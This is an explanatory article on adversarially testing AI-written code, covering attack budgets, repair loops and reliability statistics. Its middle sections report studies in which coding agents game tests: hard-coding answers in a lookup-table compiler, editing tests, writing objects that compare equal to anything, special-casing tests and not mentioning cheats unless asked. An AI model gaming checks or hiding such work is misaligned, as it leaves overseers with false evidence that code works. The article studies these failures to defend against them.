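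That doesn't mean curl had run out of faults. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, describes 45 AI findings, of which 41 identified real problems. Most were minor, and AI tools tend to find problems that no user has ever run into. A company deciding whether to attack its unpacker again should therefore consider how severe the latest breaks were as well as how many it had. Curl also has decades of use and review behind it. A new program that has survived one weekend of attack is closer to HAWK's position, with much less review.

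### Choosing when to stop

The operator must first decide how long each run may last. Ten runs of 10 million tokens use as many tokens as one run of 100 million, but they can't find the same flaws. AISI's *More compute, more capability* notes that no model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens, so any number of shorter runs would have failed. With several runs, however, one may avoid a mistaken assumption that ruins another.

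AISI offers a rough way to estimate the minimum budget. In its tests, models used thousands of tokens on tasks that take a skilled person a minute, millions on hour-long tasks and billions on week-long tasks. If a good reviewer would need a day to work out how the unpacker handles symbolic links inside nested archives, a limit of one million tokens is probably too low. The relationship varies a lot between tasks, and newer models may need fewer tokens.

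The calibration gives a better estimate, because the operator can see how much the attacker had spent when it exposed each planted fault. AISI and the security company Irregular suggest looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. It usually falls as the limit rises and then climbs again, when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. Suppose the 40 copies give these results, with every run spending its whole limit:

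| Limit per run | Faults exposed | Total cost | Cost per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 8 of 40 | $200 | $25 |
| $15 | 28 of 40 | $600 | $21 |
| $45 | 36 of 40 | $1,800 | $50 |

A $15 limit is the cheapest way to find faults, so it suits the early rounds, when the unpacker still has many. But it misses 30% of the planted faults, compared with 10% at $45. The eight additional faults found at $45 cost $150 each, and they are the kind most likely to remain at the end of the loop. In AISI's tests, about 8% of tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The final attack should therefore use the $45 limit, and the operator should try a higher one if faults are still appearing as spending nears $45.

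The operator should fix the total budget before the final attack starts. Otherwise they may be tempted to stop after an afternoon without a successful attack or, if a deadline is near, after the first run that finds nothing. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that ends a test early when its estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs without affecting the estimated scores. It requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a rare success may be what the test is meant to find. The tool could reduce the number of runs needed for calibration, but it is poorly suited to ending the final attack, because the count of breaks stays at zero until the first one is found, and an unchanging zero looks like a settled result.

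Only attempts that tested the program should count toward the budget. Le and colleagues rejected 11% of their attackers' probes, some because they had replaced the code they were supposed to test. When they rejected every probe against a program, they recorded "no evidence" instead of treating the program as secure. The unpacker's operator can also record "no evidence" for runs in which the attacker spent its money dealing with compiler errors or built only archives that fail the header check.

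When the attacker uses its whole budget without breaking the code, the timing of earlier breaks helps decide what to do next. If it broke the previous version near the end of its budget, a larger budget for the same attacker may well expose another fault. If all the breaks came early and several full runs have since found nothing, switching to a different model or set of tools is the better choice. Whether either is worth doing depends on how much damage a remaining fault could do.

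The operator should attack an accepted program again in any of these cases:

- The code, its compiler or a library it uses has changed.
- The company has started using the program for something more valuable, such as archives from customers instead of from staff.
- Someone has found a new kind of fault in a similar program.
- A clearly stronger model has become available, or the price of a strong one has fallen enough for many more strangers to afford it.
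- A date that the operator set in advance has arrived, even if nothing else has happened.

A new model should be run with a larger budget as well as the old budget. In AISI's tests, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens let the best current models reliably complete tasks that take a person about 14 hours, up from about 2. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. The old attacker is still useful, because newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks. It makes sense to rerun the old attacker on code that has changed and to spend most of the money on the new attacker.

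## Letting the generator repair its work without learning to fool the attacker

Repairing the unpacker after each break makes the loop useful, but it also weakens the final verdict. The operator measured the attacker's catch rate on programs that nobody had adjusted to its attacks. After several rounds, however, the generator has received a sample of what this attacker tests for, and the operator has discarded every version that failed.

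Repair can go wrong in three ways. The generator may remove only the symptom, for example by refusing names that begin with `../` while still accepting `photos/../../notes.txt`, which also leads out of the folder. The operator may test so many versions that the attacker eventually misses a faulty one by chance. Or someone may train the generator on the attacker's verdicts, so that it learns to repeat whatever got faulty programs past the attacker. The second problem can occur without any bad behaviour from the generator, and its probability is the easiest of the three to calculate.

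### One survivor out of twenty

Suppose every candidate the generator writes is faulty, and the attacker misses the fault in each one independently with probability 0.1. If the operator lets the generator submit 20 candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, even though the attacker is no worse at finding faults.

Most generators also write some sound programs. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this case. For a given task, let p be the probability that a candidate is sound, τ the probability that the check accepts a sound candidate, and f the probability that it accepts a faulty one. If the operator draws N independent candidates and picks at random among those that pass, the probability of ending up with a sound program is

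S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p).

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one candidate passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction a/s is the share of passing candidates that are sound. It doesn't depend on N, so drawing more candidates cannot raise it. With τ = 1 and f = 0.1, that share is 91% if half of the candidates are sound, but only 34% if one in 20 is.

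The argument goes back to *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). They took programs that had passed the ordinary tests of two benchmarks of small Python tasks and ran them on much larger test suites. Among the programs that had passed, those from weaker models were wrong more often, so some weak models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. They then added a penalty for accepting a wrong program and found that, if the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts. When the penalty was four times the benefit of a right program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty.

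Later attempts are riskier even when each attempt is independent, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the generator succeeds 90% of the time on half of its tasks and never on the other half, and the attacker again misses 10% of faulty programs. Then 89% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are sound, but only about 10% of those accepted on the second to twentieth attempts are, because most tasks that reach a second attempt are ones the generator can't do.

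Repairing a program differs from generating a new one. If the generator really fixes each fault, the twelfth version of the unpacker should be better than the first, and the calculation above is too pessimistic. But a program that needed twelve versions still deserves more suspicion than one whose first version the attacker couldn't break, and the operator can't tell them apart without a record of how many versions each took.

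Iyengar found that when stronger models wrote wrong programs, those programs were more likely to pass a fixed test suite, with rates from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This doesn't contradict Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of passing programs that were wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass. Then 69% of the weak model's accepted programs are right, compared with 97% of the strong model's. The strong model is still the better choice, but its rare mistakes are much harder to catch, so the operator should measure the attacker again after switching to a new generator.

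Adding more judges may not help. In Iyengar's study of wrong answers to a mathematics benchmark, a third of the answers fooled at least six of eight model judges. One call to a random judge accepted 50.7% of the wrong answers, and a majority vote over nine calls accepted 53.4%. Voting did help on a science benchmark. Unlike extra votes from judges, a second attacker cannot raise the miss rate, because one confirmed break is enough to reject a program.

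### Three designs for the loop

The lightest form of feedback is a written critique. In March 2026, Anthropic published a design that uses such critiques, with three agents running on Claude. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. A generator then builds one feature at a time. Before coding each one, it proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and an evaluator reviews the proposal until the two agree on a contract. The evaluator then operates the finished feature through a browser, as a user would, and scores it on several criteria. If any score falls below its threshold, the feature fails and the generator receives a detailed critique.

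A single agent was asked to build a tool for making retro video games, and it produced one whose games didn't respond to input. The three agents produced one with playable games, at more than 20 times the cost. Each setup was run only once, and the planner had also expanded the request into 16 features, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

Early versions of the evaluator found real problems but rated them unimportant and approved the feature anyway. The engineer who built the system searched the logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote the evaluator's instructions, and needed several rounds of this to get reasonable grades. The evaluator still missed bugs in deeply nested features, but it caught unfinished work that looked finished, such as a recording button in a music program that switched on and off without recording anything.

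The design has two weaknesses as a way of deciding whether to accept software. The generator helps to write the standard it must meet, so a contract for the unpacker might leave out symbolic links. The evaluator also coaches the generator whose work it finally judges. In an earlier experiment with web design, both agents had the grading criteria, and the phrase "museum quality" made the designs look more alike. That is harmless in a web page, but it shows how readily a generator adapts to the wording of a test.

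*AdverMCTS* uses the attacker's findings to steer a search. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdverMCTS*, built it for competitive programming problems that come with only a few public tests. It works like this:

1. A solver explores different lines of reasoning and turns them into complete programs.
2. Programs that pass the public tests and all earlier attack tests enter a pool.
3. An attacker reads the programs in the pool, proposes several inputs and keeps the one that produces the most different outputs.
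4. A model acting as arbiter reads the problem and the conflicting outputs. It either chooses the correct output or discards the input as invalid or ambiguous.
5. The input and its answer become a permanent test, and the search marks down the reasoning that led to the failing programs.

At the end, the system submits the program that passes the most public tests, and uses the attack tests to settle ties.

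Li and colleagues measured the attacker on programs that had passed the public tests. It exposed 165 of the 291 faulty programs, a recall of 57%. It also wrongly rejected 16% of the sound programs (its false-positive rate). Of all the programs it rejected, 79% were faulty (its precision). These figures imply that there were about 273 sound programs and that the attacker rejected 44 of them. Rejecting every program that failed an attack test would therefore have cut the share of faulty programs from 52% to 35%.

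That is a real improvement, but the attacker still missed 43% of faulty programs. If the misses were independent, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of five faulty candidates survived. The solver and attacker were small models, and stronger ones would probably do better. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the full system solved 49.7% of problems on one benchmark, compared with 43.7% for the best rival search. Its score fell to 46.0% when the attacker had no access to the programs it was attacking.

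The arbiter is a weak point. When Li and colleagues checked the tests it labelled on another benchmark against a correct solution, about 80% were valid. A majority vote among the candidate programs reached only 38%, because most candidates often agreed on a wrong output. If all the candidates agree, the attacker gets no signal, and Valentin and colleagues' incoherence estimate has the same blind spot. The old C unpacker would remove much of this uncertainty.

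*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the verdict to train the models themselves. Earlier researchers had trained a single model to write both programs and tests, which is called self-play. If the model can see its own program while writing the tests, it can earn reward by writing trivial tests that the program passes. Hiding the program prevents this, but the tests then become generic and miss faults specific to that program.

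Code-A1 uses two models with opposing rewards. The code model writes several solutions to a problem. The test model reads each solution and writes sets of five tests for it. The system runs the tests on a known correct solution, corrects any wrong expected answers and discards invalid tests. It then runs the code model's solutions on the new tests and on a "Mistake Book" of tests that earlier solutions to the same problem failed.

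Let P_old be the share of Mistake Book tests that a solution passes, P_new the share of new tests that it passes, and V the share of the test model's tests that are valid. Once the Mistake Book has entries for a problem, the rewards are

code model: (P_old + P_new)/2

test model: V/2 + (P_old − P_new + 1)/4.

A single model that collected both rewards would have an incentive to collude with itself. If P_new rose from 0 to 1, it would gain half a point as the programmer and lose a quarter of a point as the tester, so it would do better by writing easy tests. A separate test model would only lose the quarter point, so it should write harder tests. Because it gains nothing from the programmer's success, it is safe to let it read the code.

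The gains were small. Across three benchmarks, the smallest code model averaged 57.0%, compared with 56.2% after training on human-written tests and 55.9% after self-play with the code hidden. The largest model averaged 70.7%, 70.4% and 70.4% respectively. The experiment doesn't measure how much damage collusion does, because the self-play version could not see its code. Access to the code does help, since the smallest model's average fell to 55.0% when the test model could not read the solutions. Removing the Mistake Book instead lowered it to 55.8%. An operator can get a similar benefit without training by rerunning, after each repair, every test that broke the code earlier.

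Wang and colleagues judged the finished code model on separate benchmarks, not by whether its training partner could break its programs. An operator who trains a generator also needs to judge it by something other than the attacker used in training. Training can also be less direct. Stroebl and colleagues point out that developers often train reasoning models on solutions that passed a check, and any faulty solutions among them become examples to imitate.

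### Passing the tests without doing the job

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far results on visible tests can differ from how well the software really works. It gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a 1,500-line parser to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. As they worked, the agents could run visible tests, each of which checked one feature. Held-out tests then checked whether the same features worked together. Every model scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but the held-out scores varied widely.

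In the most extreme case, an agent had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" then looked up each program in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The table replaced it only because the search procedure automatically kept the program with the higher visible score.

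Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, agents wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database could join tables, group rows and filter groups, but failed when a query did all three. It passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. Some of the difference between visible and held-out scores is ordinary failure on harder tests, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in discussing the database, so their name for the whole difference, "reward hacking gap", is too broad.

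More visible tests had mixed effects. Adding tests that combined features cut the database gap from 35 percentage points to 9, but on the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points. More rounds didn't reliably help either. In an earlier study by the same group, agents optimised code for graphics chips. The gap between the share of tasks that ran faster on an isolated benchmark and the share that ran faster in real training jobs grew from 26 points after 10 steps to 58 after 100. Asking agents to review their own history for signs of gaming reduced the problem in some settings and increased it in others.

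Human supervision didn't remove the gap. Zhao and colleagues also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous supervision, using a large established test suite that contained only valid programs. The compiler passed 98% of their visible tests and 83% of the held-out ones, mostly because it accepted invalid programs. An unpacker repaired only against well-formed archives could similarly accept damaged ones.

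### When the break itself is wrong

When the attacker raises a false alarm in the repair loop, the generator can satisfy the report only by making a correct program worse. This would happen, for example, if the attacker wrongly reported that the unpacker should have kept a file. *ImpossibleBench* measures what models do in this situation.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of two coding benchmarks so that no program could both follow the written task and pass. Some tasks had one expected answer changed ("one-off"), and others had two tests that contradicted each other ("conflicting"). Models were instructed to follow the written task, so any pass counted as cheating. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) later ran newer models on the version with short programming problems. The table combines results from the two studies.

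| Model | Kind of task | Cheated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | one-off, real repositories | 76% | Zhong and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | conflicting, real repositories | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | conflicting, real repositories | 50% | Zhong and colleagues |
| o3 | conflicting, real repositories | 49% | Zhong and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | one-off, short problems | 2.9% | Zhong and colleagues |
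| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | one-off, short problems | 43% | Ghosh |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | one-off, short problems | 5.6% | Ghosh |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | one-off, short problems | 3.3% | Ghosh |

The figures for GPT-5 and the Claude 5.5 models on short problems aren't directly comparable, because Ghosh gave the Claude models tools and GPT-5 had none. None of the Claude 5.5 models passed a conflicting task.

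Some models cheated by editing the tests despite instructions not to. GPT-5 wrote an object that compared as equal to any text, so that two contradictory comparisons both succeeded. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that counted how often a test called it and returned a different answer the second time. In Ghosh's study, every cheat was a special case in the solution itself. Sixteen of the 55 cheats appeared in the agent's first version, before it had run any tests, so an agent can cheat without a long series of failures first.

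The benchmark has flaws. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excludes 54 of the repository version's 348 one-off tasks and 66 of its 348 conflicting tasks because the alterations had broken the test files in unintended ways. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, object that a model may take a contradictory test for a mistake and openly repair it, which is hardly cheating. Their own software tasks count an agent as cheating if it looks for the existing fix. By that measure, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol cheated on none of the tasks, Grok 4.7 on 15% and Kimi K3 on 53%. But GPT-6 Sol's cheating rate averaged 72% over ten kinds of task, so a model's score on one kind of cheating is weak evidence about the others.

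Several simple measures reduced cheating substantially. Hiding the tests cut the cheating rate in Zhong and colleagues' study almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and stopped the models from editing them, but didn't stop the models from writing special cases to pass them. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting short problems from 92% to 1%. Letting it stop and ask for human help cut its rate on conflicting repository tasks from 54% to 9%, but this option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

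Ghosh tried adding one sentence to the instructions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 tasks without an added sentence, on 8 when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, on 6 when told "This session is recorded", and on 1 when told not to write special cases for tests. Its success on solvable tasks didn't change. Such reminders don't always work, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after one of the two that Phan and colleagues tried.

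Other sentences in the instructions make cheating more likely. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents problems with one faulty test and forbade them to cheat. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated. An operator might well include such a sentence to explain the loop, but it would be better to leave it out.

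Seeing other agents' work had an even larger effect. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Rejecting cheats didn't fully prevent this. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one in the shared record. Most of these results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated under the same conditions. Even so, a generator shouldn't be able to browse the archive of earlier attempts.

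### Running the repair loop

The operator should choose a held-out attacker and reserve a budget for it before the first round. This attacker should use different tools and instructions from the ordinary attacker and, if possible, come from a different company. Neither the generator nor the person who writes the generator's prompts should see what the held-out attacker finds. Once the ordinary attacker has failed to break the unpacker, the held-out attacker gets one attempt at that version.

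In the example of the 20 faulty candidates, suppose the held-out attacker also misses 10% of faulty programs, independently of the ordinary attacker. If it attacks only the first candidate to survive the ordinary attacker, the chance of accepting a faulty program falls from 88% to about 9%. If the operator instead tries another candidate each time the held-out attacker finds a break, until one survives both attackers or all 20 have been tried, the chance is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. With 100 candidates, it would be 63%. Repeated attempts raise the risk even if the generator never sees the details of a break, because the operator is selecting for programs that the held-out attacker misses. If both attackers tend to miss the same faults, the 9%, 18% and 63% figures would all be higher.

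Few companies will throw away a nearly finished unpacker because of one break. They can give the break to the generator, but the attacker that found it then no longer counts as held out, so the repaired program needs a new held-out attacker. A fresh run of the same model isn't a good substitute.

The operator should also set the maximum number of versions in advance. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, allowing repeated submissions slightly raised both the success rate on solvable repository tasks, from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on conflicting ones, from 33% to 38%. Five versions might be a reasonable limit for the unpacker, after which a person should read the code and find out why it keeps failing. Complete rewrites count towards the limit, as do versions that the generator abandoned after seeing the attacker's results.

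The log should contain every version, attack and verdict, including runs that ended in an error, and the generator must not be able to change it. Ghosh ran each agent in an isolated container and recorded its actions from outside. After the container stopped, the system copied out the program and ran the hidden tests on it in a new container that the agent never saw. The same arrangement would prevent the generator from editing the unpacker's tests, the comparison script or the old C program.

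Hiding every test would make repair difficult, since the generator has to know what failed. A compromise is to show it one failing archive and the rule that archive violates, and hold back related archives. If the visible archive uses `../`, the hidden ones might use an absolute path, a symbolic link and `../` in the middle of a name. The generator should also be able to dispute a break by stopping and explaining why the report is wrong, and a person should then decide.

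Asking the generator for a final report on each repair can reveal cheating. In Ghosh's study, the agent clearly admitted all 55 cheats when it had to write such a report. Without a request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 cheats. Having a model review the repair can also help, but its approval is weak evidence when the change is large. Zhong and colleagues' reviewing models caught 86% to 89% of cheats on short problems but only 42% to 65% in real repositories, where some models accepted "backward compatibility" as an excuse for doing the opposite of the task.

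Several signs suggest that a repair is superficial:

- The new code contains a file name, size or checksum from the failing archive. An automatic search for such values is useful, but in Ghosh's study it caught only 20 of 44 cheats.
- The visible archive now works, but some of its hidden relatives still fail.
- The program gives a different result when it unpacks the same archive twice, or when the tests run in a different order.
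- The repair suppresses an error message or adds an exception near the end of the program, and leaves the code that caused the fault unchanged.
- The attacker breaks the same rule again in the next round by a slightly different route.
- The visible score jumps after a change that removes much of the program's real work, as it did when the lookup table replaced the compiler.

If one of these signs appears, the operator should undo the repair and give the generator the general rule, along with two or three different archives that violate it. The discarded repair still counts as a version.

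## Turning an unbroken result into a probability and a decision

When the final attack finds nothing, the company can install the unpacker or pay for more attacks. The choice depends on how likely the unpacker is to still contain a fault and how much damage that fault would do. That likelihood depends on both the attacker's miss rate and how often this generator's programs are sound before anyone attacks them.

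### From a miss rate to a probability

Imagine 1,000 programs like the unpacker, all from the same generator and at the same stage of the loop. Suppose 600 are sound, 400 are faulty, and the attacker fails to break 10% of the faulty ones. It then fails to break the 600 sound programs and 40 faulty ones. Of these 640 unbroken programs, 600 are sound, or 94%.

In general, if p is the probability that a program is sound before the attack and m is the attacker's miss rate, then

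P(sound, given unbroken) = p / (p + (1 − p)m).

This is Bayes' rule, and it is Iyengar's a/s with no false alarms. Three cases show how much the answer depends on both inputs:

| Sound before the attack (p) | Miss rate (m) | Sound, given unbroken |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 76% |

In the second case, the attacker is as good as in the first, but the generator is much worse. Of 1,000 programs, 100 sound ones and 90 faulty ones survive, so an unbroken program has only about a 53% chance of being sound. The third case uses the miss rate of Claude Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test, where it reviewed code without being told the rule and missed 10 of 21 bugs. Claude Mythos did worse in Semgrep's test, finding only 13.9% of the access-control flaws. If an attacker with that catch rate failed to break a program, the probability that the program is sound would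 rise only from 60% to 64%.

The same rule is easier to use with odds. A probability of 0.6 means odds of 3 to 2 that the program is sound. A failed attack multiplies the odds by 1/m, here by 10, which gives 15 to 1. To get from 60% to 99.9%, the company would need an attacker that misses only about one faulty program in 670.

False alarms can discard good programs without changing the share of survivors that are sound. If a sloppy oracle wrongly rejected a fifth of the programs that would otherwise have survived, sound and faulty alike, 480 sound and 32 faulty ones would remain. The share would still be 94%, but the company would have thrown away 120 good programs.

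The two inputs have to describe the same situation. To estimate p, the operator needs programs that this generator wrote for similar tasks and brought to the same stage of the loop. People and stronger attackers have to examine these programs much more thoroughly than usual. "Sound" should mean free of faults that the break definition covers and that would matter in use, because almost no large program is free of every fault. If 12 out of 20 earlier programs are found to be sound, the estimate is 0.6, but the 95% interval runs from 39% to 78%. With m = 0.1, the probability that an unbroken program is sound could then be anywhere from 86% to 97%. The estimate of p also tends to be too high, since a program whose fault nobody has found yet counts as sound.

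To estimate the miss rate, m, the operator needs to test the final attacker, with its actual budget and oracle, on faults like those that remain at this stage. The calibration on 40 planted faults put m between 4% and 23%. With the other inputs fixed, the probability that the program is sound is 97% at the low end of that range and 87% at the high end. If an earlier attacker has already failed to break the program, the next attacker's miss rate should be measured on faults that the earlier one missed.

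Repeated submission makes the calculation wrong even if p and m were right at the start. If the generator's first version failed, the task is probably hard for it, so the second version starts with a lower p. If that p is 15%, surviving the attack raises it only to 64%, whereas using the original p would still give 94%. Repair can also teach the generator what this attacker looks for, which raises m.

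### How many clean runs are worth having

The formula above is about whether the unpacker has a fault. For faults that nobody is trying to exploit, the company may care more about how often the program fails. Let q be the probability that the unpacker mishandles an archive drawn at random from those that staff receive. The probability that n such archives in a row cause no failure is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

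(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Valentin and colleagues derive a sample size for detecting disagreement between programs, ln(δ)/ln(1 − ε), which is the same equation solved for n. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.001, it gives 2,995 trials, close to the shortcut's 3,000.

So after 3,000 archives without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident that the unpacker fails on at most one archive in 1,000. If staff unpack 500 archives a day, that rate could still mean a failure every two days. To lower the bound to one failure a year, the operator would have to test about 550,000 archives without a failure. Running time is no obstacle, since one machine could test that many in 15 hours at a tenth of a second each.

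The difficulty is finding archives that are independent draws from the same mix the unpacker will process in use. Three thousand weekly backups of the same payroll folder are closer to one test than to 3,000. The oracle also has to detect every failure. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. Strictly speaking, the count also returns to zero whenever somebody changes the program.

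The bound doesn't apply when an adversary chooses the input, because it limits only the failure rate on ordinary archives. Suppose the company runs 3 million archives from its own files without a failure, and none of them contains a name with `../`. The company can put the failure rate on such archives below one in a million, but the first hostile archive may still write a script into the startup folder. An attacker needs only one archive that works and can send it repeatedly.

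Testing with archives from the AI attacker does not fix this. The bound would then describe how often *that attacker's* archives cause a failure, but a stranger would build different ones and learn from the results. For hostile input, the operator has to rely on the catch rate, measured on faults that a stranger could plausibly look for. The 3/n bound is useful for accidental failures in daily use, which can also do harm.

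### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

A bound of 3/n also requires very long tests when the requirement is strict. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems such as flight controls, which might be allowed a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour mission. That corresponds to an average of 10^10 hours between failures. Testing one copy until its first failure would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. One failure is also far too little data for a good estimate. A failure-free test that gave 95% confidence would have to be three times as long.

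Butler and Finelli then examined two ways around the problem, both of which resemble parts of the adversarial loop. One is a *reliability growth model*, which extrapolates from the record of past repairs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight-control standard after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would appear in only about one input in 10^14, so a tester running ten inputs a second would wait around 340,000 years for it. If breaks are becoming rarer, an operator can reasonably expect the next one to take longer to find, but the trend can't replace the testing needed to reach a very low failure rate.

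Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write three versions of the software and letting the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in 10^12 runs. Without independence, they calculated, a system that runs once a second could have a failure probability anywhere between zero and about 1% per hour. Testing for independence is no easier than testing the whole system. If two versions fail together once every 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failures. An operator who multiplies the miss rates of three AI attackers to get one in 10,000 is also assuming independence, and would have the same difficulty testing it.

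Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian reasoning. Suppose somebody has no idea of a system's failure rate and treats all rates as equally plausible. After the system has run for a time T without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

T / (T + t).

When t = T, this probability is one half. Three months of operation without failure justify even odds on the next three months, and even odds on a billion hours would require roughly a billion hours of evidence. Someone who starts with a strong belief that the system is reliable will end with a higher figure, but most of that confidence will come from the initial belief. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that one can claim with scientific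 justification "relatively modest".

Unlike a flight computer, an office unpacker receives inputs slowly but processes them quickly, which Butler and Finelli acknowledge makes a system much easier to test. In their example, a system that needs a tenth of a second per input but receives only one a day would need 1.3 years of testing instead of a million years. Very few real-time systems are like this. At the same speed, a company with 1,000 machines could run 3 billion archives through the unpacker in three and a half days. If it found no failures, it could put the failure rate below one in a billion, but this would require 3 billion representative archives, which the company does not have, and an oracle that misses no failures.

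### Estimating what the search has not yet reached

The 3/n bound uses only the number of tests. The record of what those tests did also contains some information about what the search has not yet found. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces this idea to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who were attacking the German navy's Enigma cipher during the Second World War and needed to estimate the probability of events they had never seen.

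Their answer is the *Good–Turing estimator*. Suppose a fuzzer has tried n archives, and f₁ of them each sent the unpacker down a path through its code that no other archive took. The probability that the next archive takes a new path is about f₁/n. To see why, we can treat one of the n archives, chosen at random, as the next one. Its path is new to the remaining archives only if it is one of the f₁.

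Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this to software by treating testing like a survey of insects in a rainforest. Each input is an individual insect, and each path through the program is a species. Paths seen only once or twice are the best guide to those not yet seen. An input that causes a new kind of crash would belong to a new species, so the chance of discovering any new species is an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new crash. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) calls this the residual risk of a campaign that has found no errors.

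In Böhme's example, a fuzzer called AFL tested the image library libjpeg-turbo for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so about 7 in a million further inputs would find a new path, or one every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the wait for a new path had grown to about 15 minutes. AFL's display showed the time since it last found a new path, but this was nearly useless for deciding when to stop because it could change by a factor of up to 10,000 within seconds.

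Böhme also estimated how many paths were left, using a formula by the statistician Anne Chao:

unseen ≈ ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂),

where f₂ is the number of paths that occurred exactly twice. At 24 hours, with f₁ = 95 and f₂ = 42, this comes to about 107 paths, which would mean that AFL had found 98% of all the paths it could reach. In the following six days, however, it found nearly 300 more. A tester who stopped after a day would have missed almost three times as many paths as the estimate suggested, though still only about 6% of the total. The fuzzer found no crashes in the whole week.

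One reason for such errors is that fuzzers like AFL build new inputs from old ones that reached new code, so the probability of finding a particular bug rises during the campaign. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this *adaptive bias* and propose estimators that allow for it. Other errors go in the opposite direction. If the species are pieces of code instead of whole paths, a single input that enters a new function may reach 50 new pieces, and the estimator counts these as 50 discoveries instead of one. Lee and Böhme (2026), in *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis*, note that Good–Turing estimates the expected number of new pieces of code per input, which is only an upper limit on the chance that the next input reaches any new code.

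Böhme also says that the claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. If the fuzzer starts from ordinary ZIP files and never produces a symbolic link, the code that handles symbolic links has no effect on the estimate. A residual risk of one in a million is also a risk per *fuzzer input*, not per day of ordinary use or per hostile archive.

An operator could apply the method to an AI attacker by treating each distinct idea in its logs, such as "counter overflow above four gigabytes" or "absolute path on Windows", as a species. If eight ideas each appear in only one of 20 runs, the next run should produce about 8/20 = 0.4 new ideas. If every idea has appeared several times, more runs of the same attacker will probably repeat earlier ideas. The figure is rough because somebody has to decide which ideas count as the same, but it takes almost no effort to calculate and gives some information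 even when no run finds a break.

### Three models and 121 potential issues

In November 2026, the security firm Echo published a test that seems well suited to Chao's formula. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Echo gave Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 the same three open-source packages and the same framework for finding vulnerabilities. The models reported 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 appeared in only one model's results, 20 appeared in two models' results, and one appeared in all three.

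If three capable models overlap so little, there must be more to find. Here each model is a sample, so n = 3, f₁ = 100 and f₂ = 20, and the estimated number of issues that no model reported is

(2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20) ≈ 167.

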